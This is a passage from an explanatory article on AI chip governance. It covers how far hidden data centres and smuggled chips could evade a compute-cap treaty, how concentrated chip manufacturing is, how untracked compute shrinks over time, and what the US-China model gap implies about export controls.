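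Epoch AI used public sources to identify facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A determined search might find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could verify from those sources. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is a high one, since a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 28 hours.

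These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, and the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis. Better algorithms will make detection harder, however. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, work that takes 10,000 chips now will take 1,000 in a little over two years. Inspectors could then no longer rely on looking for cooling towers and would have to distinguish data centres from buildings such as hotels.

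The smuggling record suggests that these methods would fail in a different order. Tracking new chips has already failed on a large scale, while finding hidden data centres has hardly been tried. That failure isn't a fair test of the proposal, because nobody yet follows every chip from the factory to its destination. But tracking also seems more sensitive to a low threshold than Koopmanschap and Barten allow. If it lost only one chip in a thousand, about 20,000 of 20.2 million chips would go missing, enough for nearly 170 separate hundred-day runs just over the draft treaty's cap.

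### A few manufacturers and millions of chips already sold

Regulators of AI chips have a great advantage over doping testers because advanced chips depend on a handful of companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. By contrast, a skilled chemist can make a new steroid in a small laboratory, so no agency can control the supply. Riders would have found EPO much harder to get if WADA could have counted every dose as it left one or two factories.

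The controls may end this concentration sooner than the 2032 to 2036 that Ansari expects, because a country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to learn to make them. China already produces its own AI chips, though a shortage of fast memory seems to limit how many. The MATCH Act is meant to slow this down by restricting chipmaking machines. A treaty could put inspectors in Chinese factories, which export controls can't do. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier chips today, and they expect even a simpler one to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

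Control over factories does little about chips that have already left them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. If sales had always grown at that rate, half of all the computing power ever sold would have been sold in the past nine months. A tracking system that began today would soon cover most of the total:

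untracked share after *t* months = (1/2)^(*t*/9)

After three years the share would be about 6%. This is encouraging for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because old chips would matter less over time. It's much less encouraging for a treaty, because a cap depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. If the treaty also stopped the production of new chips, the old ones would remain the whole stock. Some would wear out each year, but better algorithms would let the rest do more.

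### How far behind are Chinese models?

If the controls worked, Chinese developers should have fallen behind. In a November 2026 letter, US senators cited estimates that China's frontier AI trailed America's by six to nine months, EconoTimes reports. The real gap may be wider, because the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

A critic could say that four years of controls have gained the United States very little time, though a defender could reply that Chinese companies would otherwise have caught up or taken the lead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported part of this defence in 2024 when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

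The size of the gap can't settle this. Suppose Chinese developers know the same methods as American ones but have less compute for each training run. They can match an American model once better methods have reduced the compute it requires to what they have. If *h* is the time in which the requirement halves, then

delay = *h* × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

With a halving time of eight months, a delay of six to nine months implies that American developers used about twice as much compute. Scher's fastest estimate for developers who are catching up, a 60-fold fall each year, implies about 8 to 22 times as much. The same gap is therefore compatible with controls that reduced China's compute either barely or greatly.

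By the same formula, if smuggled chips supplied a third of China's computing power, losing them would have lengthened the delay by roughly one to five months, assuming every training run shrank in proportion. That is large compared with a gap of six to nine months, but a developer could have protected its most important run by taking computing power from less important work.

Other causes could produce a similar gap without any controls. American companies started earlier and have more money. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the output of American models, which would keep them close behind whether or not they had enough chips. Comparing only the best models also misses some effects of a chip shortage, because companies need chips to serve customers and run experiments. A country with an excellent model could still lack the chips to offer it to many people.

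The new rule on rented computing may provide better evidence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If the Chinese companies depended heavily on rented chips and can't replace them, their next models should arrive later or improve less. Renewed H200 sales would spoil this test by giving the companies more chips at the same time.
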